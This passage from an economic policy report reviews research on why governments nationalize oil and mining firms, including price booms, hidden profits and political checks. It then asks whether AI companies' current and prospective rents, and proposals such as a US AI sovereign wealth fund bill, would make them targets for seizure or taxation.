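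If a government and a company knew which year of their relationship would be the last, the government would seize everything in that year. The company would foresee this and not invest, so the year before would become the last one, and so on back to the start. An agreement can therefore last only if it has no known end date. Suppose a company's output is worth 100 a year and the government has agreed to take 30. If the government confiscates the output, it gets 100 once and nothing afterward, because the company stops investing. If it keeps the agreement, it gets 30 now and 30 in every later year, which is worth 330 at a discount rate of 10 percent. But a government that expects to fall soon might discount the future at 50 percent a year. Keeping the agreement is then worth only 90, so it confiscates. A boom can also tempt a patient government to confiscate. If this year's output is worth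 500 and later years return to normal, a 30 percent share is worth 150 now and 300 later, for a total of 450, which is less than the 500 it could confiscate.

In Thomas and Worrall's model, the company at first invests less than would be efficient, so that there is less to take, and postpones most of the government's income. A government that is owed a lot next year has more to lose by breaking the agreement this year, so the company can safely invest more as time passes. In a boom, the company has to promise the government still more later. The company's expected returns decline over the years, as Vernon observed, but in this model both sides plan the decline from the beginning. The model also gives a reason for tax holidays, which may be the first stage of an agreement that pays the state later rather than a sign of government weakness.

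Some evidence suggests that oil companies behave like this. Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2022), in *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights*, studied the oil majors' assets that began production between 1974 and 1999. Investment, production and tax payments came two years later in countries with weak institutions than in countries with strong institutions. They also extended the data back to 1960 to include a period when a credible military threat protected the companies, and concluded from the comparison that the risk of expropriation caused the delay.

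No seizures occur in Thomas and Worrall's model, because the parties foresee every temptation and adjust the terms to remove it. To explain why governments seize oil companies even though both sides lose by it, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, allow the company to cheat as well. In their model, a company that faces too high a tax bill can keep the whole year's revenue and pay nothing, which limits how much the government can charge. When the oil price is very high, that limit falls well short of what the field is earning, and the government can get the rest only by taking the field. Doing so sacrifices efficient production in future years, and governments are more likely to do it where no parliament or court can stop them.

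Stroebel and van Benthem (2013), in *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation*, object that oil companies do not usually refuse to pay their taxes. This is a fair criticism if one reads the model literally, since an oil company that kept a year's revenue would lose its license and probably its tankers. But a company can pay less than it owes without openly defaulting, by moving profits to a subsidiary abroad, which would put a similar limit on what the state can collect.

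### Who carries the price risk

Stroebel and van Benthem's own explanation begins with the damage a falling oil price can do to a government's budget. They cite an International Monetary Fund sample of oil producers in which a typical drop in the 2005 price would have worsened the average government's budget balance by nearly 10 percent of GDP. A large oil company can bear such swings more easily, so both sides have a reason to agree that the company will effectively insure the government by paying it a fairly steady amount, and in return keep the extra profit when the price is high.

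Insurance of this kind creates the motive for seizure. The contract helps the government in a slump, but in a boom the foreign company keeps the windfall, and the more insurance the contract gave, the more attractive it is to break. A company that knew exactly how much the government would lose by seizing the field could offer terms just generous enough to prevent it. Because the company doesn't know, it may prefer a contract that satisfies most governments and accept that a few, which turn out to lose little by a seizure, will take the field when prices rise.

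Real contracts add to the temptation to seize. Stroebel and van Benthem ran 2,468 oil and gas agreements from 38 countries outside OPEC, the oil exporters' organization, through a commercial tax simulator. The state's income rose almost in a straight line with the oil price, because most taxes depend on output, revenue or profit, and very few on the price itself. A contract that gave the state a steeply rising share at high prices would remove much of the temptation, but few countries had one. Stroebel and van Benthem also found less insurance against price swings in the contracts of countries that would lose little by expropriating and of countries with more expertise in producing oil themselves. Companies have the most reason to fear that these countries will seize a windfall, so they seem to take that risk into account when they negotiate.

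### Profits that the tax office cannot see

A 50 percent tax on a company's profits collects half of them only if the company reports them all. In *Power Grab* (2020), Mahdavi argues that companies can hide profits from the tax authorities, and that a government can find out what its oil really earns by running the industry itself. A review in War on the Rocks counts the book's account of the roles of timing and information among its contributions.

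Under the decision rule, if a company reports only 60 percent of its profit, a 50 percent tax collects 30 percent of its actual profit instead of 50 percent. The gain from seizure in the first row of the table then rises from 200 to 400, and the state seizes a firm that it would otherwise have taxed. Even Norway's 78 percent tax would not prevent a seizure if the company reported less than about 58 percent of its profit. Anglo-Iranian's closed books may have had this effect in Iran.

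Governments have cheaper ways to deal with hidden profits than seizure, however. Norway's price board partly addresses the problem, and a government that lacks accountants can hire them. State ownership doesn't guarantee honest accounts either, because a state company's managers also know more than the ministry does. Venezuela's PDVSA spent heavily on refineries abroad in the 1980s and 1990s, which kept some of its money away from the finance ministry. Hidden profits are a strong reason for seizure only if the government trusts its own managers more than its tax inspectors.

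Much also depends on what kind of state company takes over. Mahdavi separates operational nationalization, in which the state company produces the oil, from ownership nationalization, in which it holds title to the industry while others do most of the work. According to a roundtable on the book in Texas National Security Review, operational control lets the state decide how fast to extract. It also tempts the company to produce too much now and spend too little on new reserves and technology. In terms of the rule, the state learns the true profit but *e* falls over time. With ownership alone, private operators keep *e* high, but they still keep the accounts, so the state may not learn the true profit.

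### Trading efficiency for equality

*Privatization and Nationalization Cycles* (Chang, Hevia and Loayza, 2010) models a government that cares about how income is distributed, whereas the governments discussed so far wanted money for their budgets. In the model, state ownership spreads the income from a resource more evenly than private ownership does, but it weakens people's incentives to work hard, so there is less income to spread.

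In the decision rule's example, the firm earns 100 under private ownership, of which the public gets 50 in tax and the owners keep 50. Under state ownership it earns 70, all of which goes to the public, so the public gains 20 and the owners lose 50. A government should accept this trade only if it thinks a dollar in public hands is worth at least two and a half times as much as a dollar in the owners' hands. It might think so if the owners are a handful of billionaires, but probably not if they are poor pensioners.

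This is why the owners' nationality matters so much. If the owners are foreign, a government can ignore their loss of 50 and count only the gain of 20. If they are citizens, the country is 30 poorer overall, and some of the owners vote. A government that cared only about its budget would treat the two cases the same, apart from the penalties.

Chang, Hevia and Loayza (2018), the published version of the paper, also considers how commodity prices and the tax system affect the choice. A higher price makes private owners richer compared with everyone else, which strengthens the case for nationalizing to reduce inequality. When the price falls, there is less inequality to correct and the efficiency lost under state ownership matters more, so governments privatize. This would produce cycles of nationalization and privatization. A tax system that already spreads the income widely reduces the need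 for state ownership. Such a system therefore addresses both the fiscal and the distributive motive, provided that voters can see where the tax money goes.

### High prices

Most of these models predict that high prices lead to seizures. Duncan (2006), in *Price or politics?*, tested this on bauxite, copper, lead, nickel, silver, tin and zinc in the developing countries that exported the most of them. Mahdavi (2014), in *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*, tested it on oil producers over the sixty years after the Second World War. The percentages in the table are the chances of a seizure in a given year.

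| Study | Sample | What counts | Effect of price | Effect of political institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guriev and colleagues | Oil worldwide, from 1960 | Nationalization of foreign-owned producers | Likelier when the price is above its trend | Likelier with few checks on the executive or little democracy |
| Duncan | 7 minerals, 27 developing countries, 1960–2002 | Seizures, forced share sales and tax rises aimed at the investor | 10.1% in booms, 1.5% otherwise | Likelier in democracies |
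| Mahdavi | Oil, 62 countries, 1945–2005 | Founding of a majority state-owned oil company | About 1% at an average price, 4% at an extreme one | 3% in a full autocracy, under 1% in a full democracy |

Guriev and colleagues compared each country with itself at other times, so permanent differences between countries such as Libya and Canada could not produce the result. Mahdavi used a statistical model that gives each country its own baseline and starts from expert opinion, which helps when the event is so rare. His extreme price is three standard deviations above the average. The 1973–74 oil shock was even larger, and his estimate for Qatar rose from 35 to 62 percent in one year.

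Duncan's data cover 2,408 combinations of mineral, country and year, 50 of which include an expropriation. He defined a boom as a price at least 50 percent above the long-run average. Booms made up 7 percent of the observations but 34 percent of the expropriations. He found no sign that governments acted out of desperation when prices were low, and neither slow growth nor constitutional upheaval made expropriation more likely. The statistical tests probably overstate the certainty of these results, because the 50 decisions were not independent. Fifteen of them concerned bauxite in the 1970s. Several bauxite exporters formed a producers' association in 1974 and then raised their demands at around the same time.

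Duncan also helps explain why governments seized firms in response to booms that turned out to be short. Mineral prices had been falling for most of a century before they rose in the late 1960s, and widely read books then predicted that the world would run out of raw materials. A government that believed those forecasts would have compared the gain from a permanently higher profit with the cost of seizure, as in the second row of the decision table. When prices slumped in the 1980s, the seizures came to look like terrible decisions.

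Kennedy and Tiede found little sign that prices affect takeovers, even though they studied oil in the same years as the published version of Guriev and colleagues' paper. The difference in results must therefore come from how the researchers measured prices and takeovers or from what else they took into account. This dispute is about oil, so it does not affect the evidence for a price effect in other minerals.

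A bigger problem is that a link between prices and seizures does not explain why a government seizes instead of taxing. Of Duncan's 50 expropriations, 20 were seizures of assets, 12 were forced increases in the state's shareholding and 18 were tax increases, including two compulsory wage rises that he treated as taxes. His separate regressions for each type gave much the same results. High prices evidently made governments want more money, but did not push them toward ownership in particular. Guriev and colleagues looked only at ownership, as did Mahdavi, so neither could compare it with the tax rises that governments chose instead.

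Mahdavi's comparison of Iran and Saudi Arabia comes closer to testing the choice between seizing and taxing. His model gives Iran a low chance of nationalizing in 1951, when oil was cheap, so he looked at how each country split its oil income with the foreign company and that company's home government. From 1943 to 1951 Iran received 27 percent and Saudi Arabia 62 percent. The Saudi king also wanted more, and in 1948 his officials asked Aramco, the American-owned company that produced the country's oil, whether it could pay them some of the income tax it owed the US government. In December 1950 Aramco agreed to a new Saudi tax that split the profits equally. Much of the cost fell on the US Treasury, because Aramco could credit the new tax against its US tax. Saudi Arabia, which could raise *t*, did not begin to nationalize Aramco until 1974. Two countries cannot prove a general rule, however,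 and Saudi Arabia also had good reasons to stay close to the United States. Iran had been offered an equal split as well, though late and in secret.

### Elections and checks on power

The studies disagree about how democracy affects nationalization. Mahdavi finds more nationalization where rulers face few constraints, as do Guriev and colleagues. Duncan finds the opposite. He estimates that during a boom in the 1960s or 1970s, a long-independent country had a 6 percent chance of expropriating in a given year if its government was the most autocratic, and a 50 percent chance if it was the most democratic.

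*Democracy and Expropriations* (Christensen 2010) proposed a way to reconcile them by separating elections, which may remove a leader, from courts and legislatures, which may block the leader's plans. Christensen modelled a president who can expropriate a foreign investment and spend the money on his own supporters. If the president will probably lose the next election, his successor will bear the loss of investment, so elections encourage expropriation. But voters can also punish a president who frightens investors away. In the model, this second effect outweighs the first only when elections are competitive enough for voters' judgment to decide them. Up to that point, more competition makes expropriation more likely, while checks and balances make it less likely throughout. Christensen's tests on Duncan's data supported these predictions.

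This reading of the disagreement is plausible, but it reuses the same 50 cases, so the sample is no larger. Some of the gap may come from differences between the samples. The oil producers include the Gulf monarchies, which all nationalized, while the bauxite exporters include Jamaica, a lively democracy whose main step in 1974 was to impose a heavy levy on the companies. A researcher who counts levies as expropriation will find more of it by democracies than one who counts only changes of ownership. Duncan's separate regressions suggest that this is not the whole explanation, but each used 20 cases or fewer.

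If Christensen is right, knowing whether a country is classed as a democracy does little to help predict a seizure. It would help more to know how soon the leader expects to leave office and who could stop the leader before then.

### Imitation and penalties

Governments also copy one another. Mahdavi found that a country was more likely to nationalize its oil in the year after others had done so, especially those in its own region, and that the effect of each year's takeovers faded after about two years. He controlled for the oil price, so the shared boom of the 1970s cannot easily explain the whole pattern. His explanation is that the first country to act takes the risk of retaliation and each later one has less to fear, which corresponds to smaller penalties in the decision rule.

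Other governments also learn from a successful example. Mahdavi, writing for ISEP, an energy policy institute at Johns Hopkins University, says that leaders nationalize when they see others getting better deals. In 1949 an Iranian member of parliament complained that Iran would get seven shillings a ton under a proposed agreement while Venezuela was getting about thirty. This works through *t*, because a government learns that it could have been collecting more tax. It need not lead to seizure, since Iraq got its equal split by hinting at what Iran had just done.

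Penalties for seizure have worked less well than their designers hoped. In 1962 Congress required the president to suspend aid to any country that took American property and failed to meet its legal obligations within six months. Thomas and Worrall report that the United States invoked the rule once, in 1963, against Sri Lanka, which had nationalized some facilities of American oil distributors. Sri Lanka then took over nearly all the rest, since it had already lost the aid and had nothing more to lose. The threat of a penalty can discourage a first seizure, but imposing it can remove the reason not to seize more. Washington gradually weakened the rule and dropped it in practice in 1973.

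### Why expropriation declined

Even during the wave of expropriations in the 1960s and 1970s, most foreign investors kept their property. Stephen Kobrin, who compiled the standard record of expropriations in developing countries, found that governments in 76 countries seized at least 1,535 firms or forced their sale between 1960 and 1976. He found that this was less than 5 percent of all foreign-owned firms in those countries (cited in Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez 2023). Expropriation was also concentrated, with 28 governments responsible for 374 of the 598 acts of expropriation that researchers recorded from 1960 to 1985.

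Takeovers of foreign companies peaked in 1975 and then fell quickly. Kobrin argued in 1984 that governments had taken over these companies mainly to control them, and that by the end of the 1970s they had the laws and trained officials to do so by regulation. Once a state can audit and tax a company, it no longer needs to own it for that purpose. Minor (1994) extended the record to 1992, found that the decline had continued, and agreed with Kobrin's explanation. He thought a revival was unlikely soon because governments were selling state companies.

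Duncan's simpler explanation is that prices fell, so there was little left to seize. Prices clearly matter, because takeovers returned in Bolivia, Venezuela and Russia when oil became expensive again in the 2000s. But Kobrin's explanation may also be partly right, because Duncan's own estimates show expropriation becoming rarer even in boom years, which cheaper minerals cannot explain. For a country midway between autocracy and democracy, the chance of expropriation in a boom year fell from 22 percent in the 1960s and 1970s to 0.6 percent afterward, though the second figure is rough because it rests on a single expropriation after 1980.

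Governments may also have run out of things to take. Mahdavi removes a country from his oil data once it has nationalized, because it cannot nationalize again unless it privatizes first. Most of the large oil exporters had nationalized by 1980, so a decline in seizures among the remaining countries would not show that governments had become more respectful of property.

### Foreign mines and domestic technology firms

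Almost all of this evidence concerns foreign companies that extracted natural resources in poorer countries. *Resource-based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies* (Hajzler, 2011) points out that expropriation is more common in resources than in other industries. Part of the reason is the one Vernon gives, that the costs are sunk and the deposits can't be moved. Christensen adds that the metal sells for much the same price whoever owns it. Tests of the obsolescing bargain in manufacturing have given weaker results. A price effect found in copper mines may therefore be a poor guide to how governments would treat a firm that has to keep inventing things.

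Foreign ownership also affects the choice. A domestic firm's owners, including anyone whose pension fund holds its shares, can vote, lobby and go to the country's own courts, but no foreign power is likely to send warships or cut off aid on their behalf. A rich country's tax office can also demand a domestic firm's accounts, so hidden profits are a weaker reason to seize it, though companies with subsidiaries in low-tax countries still hide a good deal.

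There is little evidence from rich democracies. Duncan found 11 expropriations in Australia and Canada between 1960 and 1996, with a chance of 9.3 percent in boom years and 1.3 percent in others. He concluded that developed countries behave much like developing ones. But his definition of expropriation includes tax increases aimed at an investor, so the finding is better evidence that rich democracies want a larger share in a boom than that they seize firms to get it.

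Mahdavi defines nationalization so broadly that he counts Canada as having nationalized its oil in 1975, when it set up Petro-Canada. But the company grew largely by buying private firms that agreed to sell, and most of the Canadian industry remained private. By the same definition, Norway would have nationalized its oil by founding Statoil.

The United States is a clear miss for Mahdavi's model, which estimates a 10 percent chance that the country would nationalize oil in 1974. The country had record prices, unpopular oil companies and long lines at gas stations. The government left the companies in possession of their fields and kept price controls on domestic crude oil. When it began to lift those controls, Congress passed a windfall profit tax in 1980 to capture part of the companies' gain.

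## Do AI firms earn rents large enough to be worth taking?

The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company made £83.6 million in the year before Iran nationalized it. The two best-known developers of general AI models were still losing money in the autumn of 2026.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, and made an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) summarizes these figures from the prospectus for the company's stock market listing. Anthropic had made an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. It mainly blamed the price of computing power bought at short notice, and it also booked $2 billion for matching its employees' donations to charity. Without that charge and the cost of paying staff in shares, it would have made a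 profit of about $2.6 billion, or 15 percent of revenue. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that investors can convert into shares.

Anthropic has also committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), $70 billion of this is due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. A government that took over the company would have to honor these contracts or break them.

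OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had revenue of $10 billion in the same quarter. Reports of its operating loss range from $10.9 billion to $13.5 billion, probably because the lower figure leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). On the higher figure, OpenAI lost $1.35 for every dollar of revenue. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier, according to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). The company expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and reportedly had $130 billion left.

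The two companies' combined revenue is $108 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. US GDP is roughly $32 trillion, so a government that took all of that revenue, leaving nothing to cover the companies' costs, would gain about a third of one percent of GDP.

### Why a loss-making firm can be worth trillions

Investors nevertheless value Anthropic more highly than almost any company in the world. Its initial public offering valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. By early December its shares were trading 45 percent higher, which implies a value of about $2.2 trillion.

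A share price reflects the present value of a company's expected future earnings. Suppose Anthropic's owners want a return of 10 percent a year, receive nothing for five years, and expect profits to grow by 4 percent a year after that. To justify a price of $2.2 trillion today, the company would have to earn about $213 billion after tax in the sixth year. If investors wanted 15 percent because of the risk, it would have to earn nearly $490 billion. Since the company's assets would sell for far less than $2.2 trillion, most of the price consists of expected rents that do not yet exist.

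So market value is a poor guide to what a treasury could spend, and this applies equally to an estimate of $7 trillion for a proposed public fund of AI shares. A firm's market value is also an average over very different futures. An expected profit of $213 billion could mean one chance in five of about $1 trillion and four chances in five of nothing. A government would want to seize the firm only in the good case, when its profits would look excessive relative to the money invested. Failed AI companies correspond to the dry wells in Boadway and Keen's oil exploration example.

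A firm can also earn a quasi-rent while reporting a loss. Anthropic spends money on developing its next models as well as running its current ones. Suppose, for illustration, that $7 billion of the $17.5 billion it spent in the third quarter went to development. A new owner that stopped developing models would turn the loss into a surplus of $6.5 billion a quarter, for as long as customers kept buying an aging product.

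### Where the profit is now

The big profits are further up the supply chain. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train and run AI models, earned net income of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That is 56 cents of profit on each dollar of sales. A normal return on Nvidia's capital would account for only a small part of this profit, so most of it is rent, at least on paper.

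| Link in the chain | Examples | What is scarce | Profit at present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | Leading designs and the software that goes with them | $65.3 billion in a quarter |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC in Taiwan | The most advanced factories | High |
| Memory chips | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Factory capacity | High, but historically cyclical |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Data centers with power and chips | High overall, with very heavy spending |
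| Model development | Anthropic, OpenAI | The best model, often for a few months | Operating losses |
| Use of AI | Banks, law firms, software companies | Varies | Hard to separate from other profit |

The cloud companies are harder to judge because they also sell advertising, groceries and office software. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and their peers spent around $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), and much of what they now earn from AI has to pay for that. They seem to earn a scarcity rent on top of this, since Anthropic pays significantly more for computing at short notice than under its long contracts.

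Firms that use AI may gain a great deal or nothing. A law firm that uses it to halve its costs keeps the savings only until its competitors do the same, and then clients get them through lower fees. The Congressional Research Service reports that automated coding has already reduced revenue at certain software companies that supply AI users.

A government that wanted money this year would therefore target Nvidia first, then the chip and memory factories, though most of the leading factories are in Taiwan and South Korea, where Washington could not seize them. The US government's cut of Nvidia's sales to China is a small example of a government taking chip revenue. A government that seized the AI developers now would also take on their losses.

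Nvidia's profits may be less secure than an oil company's. Its data center business sold $107.6 billion of equipment in the quarter, about four times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. Nvidia has many other customers, but the gap means much of the money for chips comes from investors, lenders and the cloud companies' older businesses, and not yet from people who pay to use AI. If that funding stopped, a large part of the rent would disappear. In the long run, the whole supply chain can earn only what final users are willing to pay.

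### Why developers might never earn much

The price of a given level of AI performance falls steeply each year, according to the research group Epoch AI. Falling costs don't hurt a firm that can hold its prices, but Anthropic estimates that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion because customers used so much more.

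Developers pass on these savings because of competition. OpenAI's revenue stopped growing after customers disliked one new model, while Google gained market share and Amazon released a well-received open model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so any cloud company can sell access to it for little more than the cost of computing. A developer with a better model can charge more, but open models tend to catch up within months, whereas an oil company with the best field in the country doesn't face comparable competition.

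In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus compared productivity with profits in US business from 1948 to 2001. He estimated that innovators captured about 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations and that consumers got nearly all the rest. Innovators kept around 7 percent at first, and competitors then reduced that share by about a fifth each year.

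If AI developers kept only 2.2 percent of the value they create, which is Nordhaus's estimate of what innovators keep on average, their profits would be tiny compared with their effect on the economy. If AI doubled GDP, for example, half of the new GDP would be due to AI, and 2.2 percent of that half is 1.1 percent of GDP. But Nordhaus's estimate covers the whole economy, including many improvements that nobody could patent or keep secret. Some innovators keep far more, as Nvidia is doing. So although the estimate is a good reason to doubt that a useful technology must make its inventors rich, it is a weak basis for predicting what one industry will earn.

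### Why the rents might be very large

The argument that AI firms will earn large rents, by contrast, starts with economies of scale. Training a model costs the same whether it has a thousand users or a billion, so the developer with the most customers can spend the most on the next model and still charge the least. Korinek and Vipra (2025) suggest that these economies of scale push AI markets toward concentration. If only two or three companies could afford to keep up, they would have much less reason to cut prices.

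Computing power may also stay scarce. A developer that has secured years of capacity at a fixed price gains when the market price rises, much as a company with an old, cheap oil lease does in a boom. Anthropic's huge commitments are partly a bet on continued scarcity. If computing power became plentiful, the same contracts would leave the developer paying more than the market price.

The largest possible source of rent is the wage bill. American employers spend slightly more than half of GDP on their employees. A company that sells a substitute for workers can charge up to what the workers cost, provided no competitor offers it for less. These profits are still a forecast, since the Congressional Research Service had found no evidence as of July 2026 that AI had widely disrupted the labor market.

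### How large they would have to be

Let *s* be AI profits as a share of GDP. If the state raises its take from those profits by 50 percentage points, it gains 0.5*s*. To gain 5 percent of GDP, AI profits must equal 10 percent of GDP. For American firms that now pay about a quarter of their profits in federal and state tax, the increase would bring the total take to around 75 percent, slightly less than Norway collects from oil. The table applies the formula to the United States, where federal revenue is about 17 percent of GDP.

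| AI profits, share of GDP | Gain, share of GDP | Gain per year | Gain as share of federal revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.4% | $130 billion | 2% |
| 2% | 1% | $320 billion | 6% |
| 6% | 3% | $960 billion | 18% |
| 10% | 5% | $1.6 trillion | 29% |
| 25% | 12.5% | $4.0 trillion | 74% |

The AI industry would have to grow enormously to matter as much to the United States as oil does to Norway, let alone to Saudi Arabia. The World Bank estimates that oil rents in 2021 were 6 percent of GDP in Norway, about a quarter in Saudi Arabia and about two fifths in Iraq. Nvidia's current profits, some of which it earns abroad, equal about 0.8 percent of US GDP. If AI profits reached 6 percent of GDP, the gain from seizing them would matter about as much to Washington as oil royalties did to Iran before 1951. At 10 percent, the gain would cover most of the federal deficit, but AI profits would have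 to be twelve times Nvidia's, and all US corporate profits together now equal roughly an eighth of GDP.

Suppose the AI industry made profits equal to 10 percent of GDP. As a rough calculation, if it kept half its revenue as profit, a little less than Nvidia does now, it would need revenue of 20 percent of GDP. If it earned this by doing people's jobs for 80 percent of what they cost, it would have to replace workers who now earn a quarter of GDP, nearly half of the country's wage bill. AI that produced entirely new goods and services could earn the same profits while replacing fewer people.

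Part of *s* would be a normal return on capital rather than rent. The Congressional Research Service cites an investment manager's estimate that the world will spend an additional $7.5 trillion on AI from 2026 through 2030. If equipment worth $5 trillion were still in use at the end, investors would need $500 billion a year, or 1.6 percent of US GDP, to earn a normal return of 10 percent.

In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, Nayebi (2025) estimates how capable AI must become to pay for a transfer to the whole population worth 11 percent of GDP. The answer depends heavily on the share of AI income that the public captures through taxes or ownership. If the public captures about 15 percent, AI would have to be five to seven times as productive as today's automation at the tasks it can do. At 33 percent, it would have to be 3.2 times as productive. The model's formula implies that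 a 100 percent share would lower this only to about 1.5 times, even if the state ran the firms as well as their owners had. Most of the benefit therefore comes from raising the share from 15 to 33 percent, which a tax could do. Nayebi counts all capital income from AI as rent, including the normal return, so the model overstates how much a state could safely take.

### The shrinking tax on wages

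A government might also need the money more than it does now. Income and payroll taxes bring in about four fifths of US federal revenue, mostly from wages, while corporate tax brings in less than a tenth.

When software replaces a worker, the tax on that worker largely disappears. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) puts this tax at about a third of what the worker costs, or about $33,000 on a job that costs an employer $100,000. If the employer automated the job and the whole $100,000 became American profit, federal corporate tax at 21 percent would collect $21,000, or less if part of the money went to a supplier abroad. The loss of revenue is temporary if the worker finds another job at similar pay.

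In the extreme case above, AI replaces workers who earn a quarter of GDP. If none of them found new work, the treasury would lose labor taxes worth about 8 percent of GDP. If AI profits were 10 percent of GDP and the government took 75 percent of them, it would collect 7.5 percent of GDP. Taxes on the industry's suppliers and customers would add some revenue, but most of the total would only replace the lost labor taxes.

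Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive a ceiling on how much any government can raise by taxing labor. If α is the share of income that goes to capital and ε measures how strongly people cut their working hours when taxes rise, then:

maximum labor tax revenue ÷ output = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

If ε is 0.5 and a third of income goes to capital, roughly as now, labor taxes can raise at most 50 percent of output. That maximum falls to 33 percent when capital gets 60 percent of income, and to under 10 percent when capital gets 90 percent. US taxes at all levels of government now raise around 25 percent of GDP, and labor taxes alone could no longer raise that much once capital's share passed about 71 percent. The economy might have grown so much by then that revenue was higher in dollars, but voters would probably expect public spending to have grown too.

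Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxes and do not conclude that the state should take over AI companies. They would first rely on consumption taxes, which reach spending whether the money came from wages or shares. They would also tax rents heavily where officials can distinguish them from the reward for earlier risky investment. They recommend taxing AI capital directly only later, when AI systems absorb much of what the economy produces and people consume a shrinking share. Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though Anthropic had no input into the paper.

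Over a shorter horizon, the pressure on budgets looks much milder. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models the European Union, where governments tax labor more heavily than capital and pay for most health care and education. In the main scenario, machines take over another 5 percent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 percent in public services. Output grows by 12 percent, but the deficit widens by nearly 1 percent of output, because income moves from wages to lightly taxed capital and people want more public services as they get richer. If governments held public services at their present level, the deficit would shrink by 1.5 percent of output.

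By the formula above, AI profits of 2 percent of GDP would close a gap of 1 percent. That is far more plausible than 10 percent, but the leading AI companies are American, and a European government can't easily tax profits that arise in California. Bastani and colleagues also assume a perfectly competitive private sector, so their main scenario has no AI rents to seize.

### Monopoly, competition and the profit tax

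Whether the profits grow as wages shrink depends on competition among AI producers. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an economy in which people build AI, which then does some of the work that people do. Some workers, such as translators and routine programmers, compete with AI. Others, such as machine learning engineers, can build it or work alongside it. In the model, everyone works the same hours whatever the pay, and displaced workers move to other tasks at lower wages instead of becoming unemployed.

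When many producers compete, the price of AI equals the cost of making it, so the producers earn no profit. This remains true in an example where spending on AI rises to a third of GDP. The gains go to the engineers, whose wages rise faster than GDP, and to the wider economy. A government that seized every AI producer could use their software but would gain no additional income, so it could do more for translators by taxing the engineers.

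An AI monopolist charges more and sells less than competing firms would, and it makes a profit. Jackson and Kanik ask whether a tax on that profit could restore the wages of the workers who lose out. It cannot at first, because when AI has only just become good enough to compete with people, the monopolist has a thin margin and few sales, so its profit is very small. The fall in wages, by contrast, affects every worker who competes with AI, including those who keep their jobs. In one simulation, the entire profit covers the lost wages only once AI is about six times as productive as it was when firms first adopted it. After that point, a profit tax is enough by itself.

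If the model is right, voters will demand compensation before AI firms earn the rents that could pay for it. A government under that pressure might be tempted to seize a company that could not yet fund the compensation.

The model makes taxing the monopolist look safer than it probably is. Any profit tax below 100 percent leaves the company's output unchanged, because the output that earns the most profit before tax also leaves the most after it. At 100 percent the company has no reason to prefer one level of output to another, and Jackson and Kanik assume that it then produces as much as a competitive industry would. More importantly, AI in their model improves by itself. Nobody has to pay for research or risk money on an AI system that fails, so all of the monopolist's profit is rent. In reality some of that profit would be quasi-rent that pays for developing the next system.

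Jackson and Kanik find that competition, combined with taxes on those who gain most, can leave all workers better off than a monopoly that the government taxes only in part. But competition also removes the profits. Nayebi finds that opening up a concentrated AI market can shrink the pool of income available to the public. A treasury that owned a dominant AI company, or depended on taxing one, would therefore lose money by letting in competitors. In a competitive market, the treasury could lose much of its wage tax revenue and have almost no developer profits to tax instead. It would then have to tax consumption, or the chip makers, landowners and engineers who had gained.

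## Has anyone moved to take ownership of AI firms for the money?

No government had seized a frontier AI firm by early December 2026. But that year a socialist senator, a Republican president and the head of OpenAI all suggested that the American public should own part of the industry. They disagreed about how much, and about whether companies should have a choice. Only the senator proposed a law that would force companies to hand anything over.

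### Half of every AI company

US Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service lists it as S. 4825. The bill would tax large AI companies in shares instead of cash. Each company would issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held half of the total, so a company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million. Existing owners would keep their shares, but these would represent only half of the company.

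The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centers, the chips and computers that go into them, advanced robotics, or AI models whose training took at least 10²⁵ calculations. It would therefore cover AI developers as well as Nvidia and the cloud companies, which now make most of the profit. Businesses that buy a lot of AI products would have to tell the tax authorities who their suppliers are, which would make it harder for a company to hide its receipts.

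Many of these companies also have other businesses. The Federal Trade Commission would make them split off their AI businesses within 90 days, so Google would have to separate its models and AI data centers from its search engine. That is much faster than the breakup of AT&T's telephone monopoly, which took about two years after the company agreed to it in 1982. Moving abroad would not usually help, because a company would generally still count as American for tax purposes if its old shareholders kept more than half of the stock.

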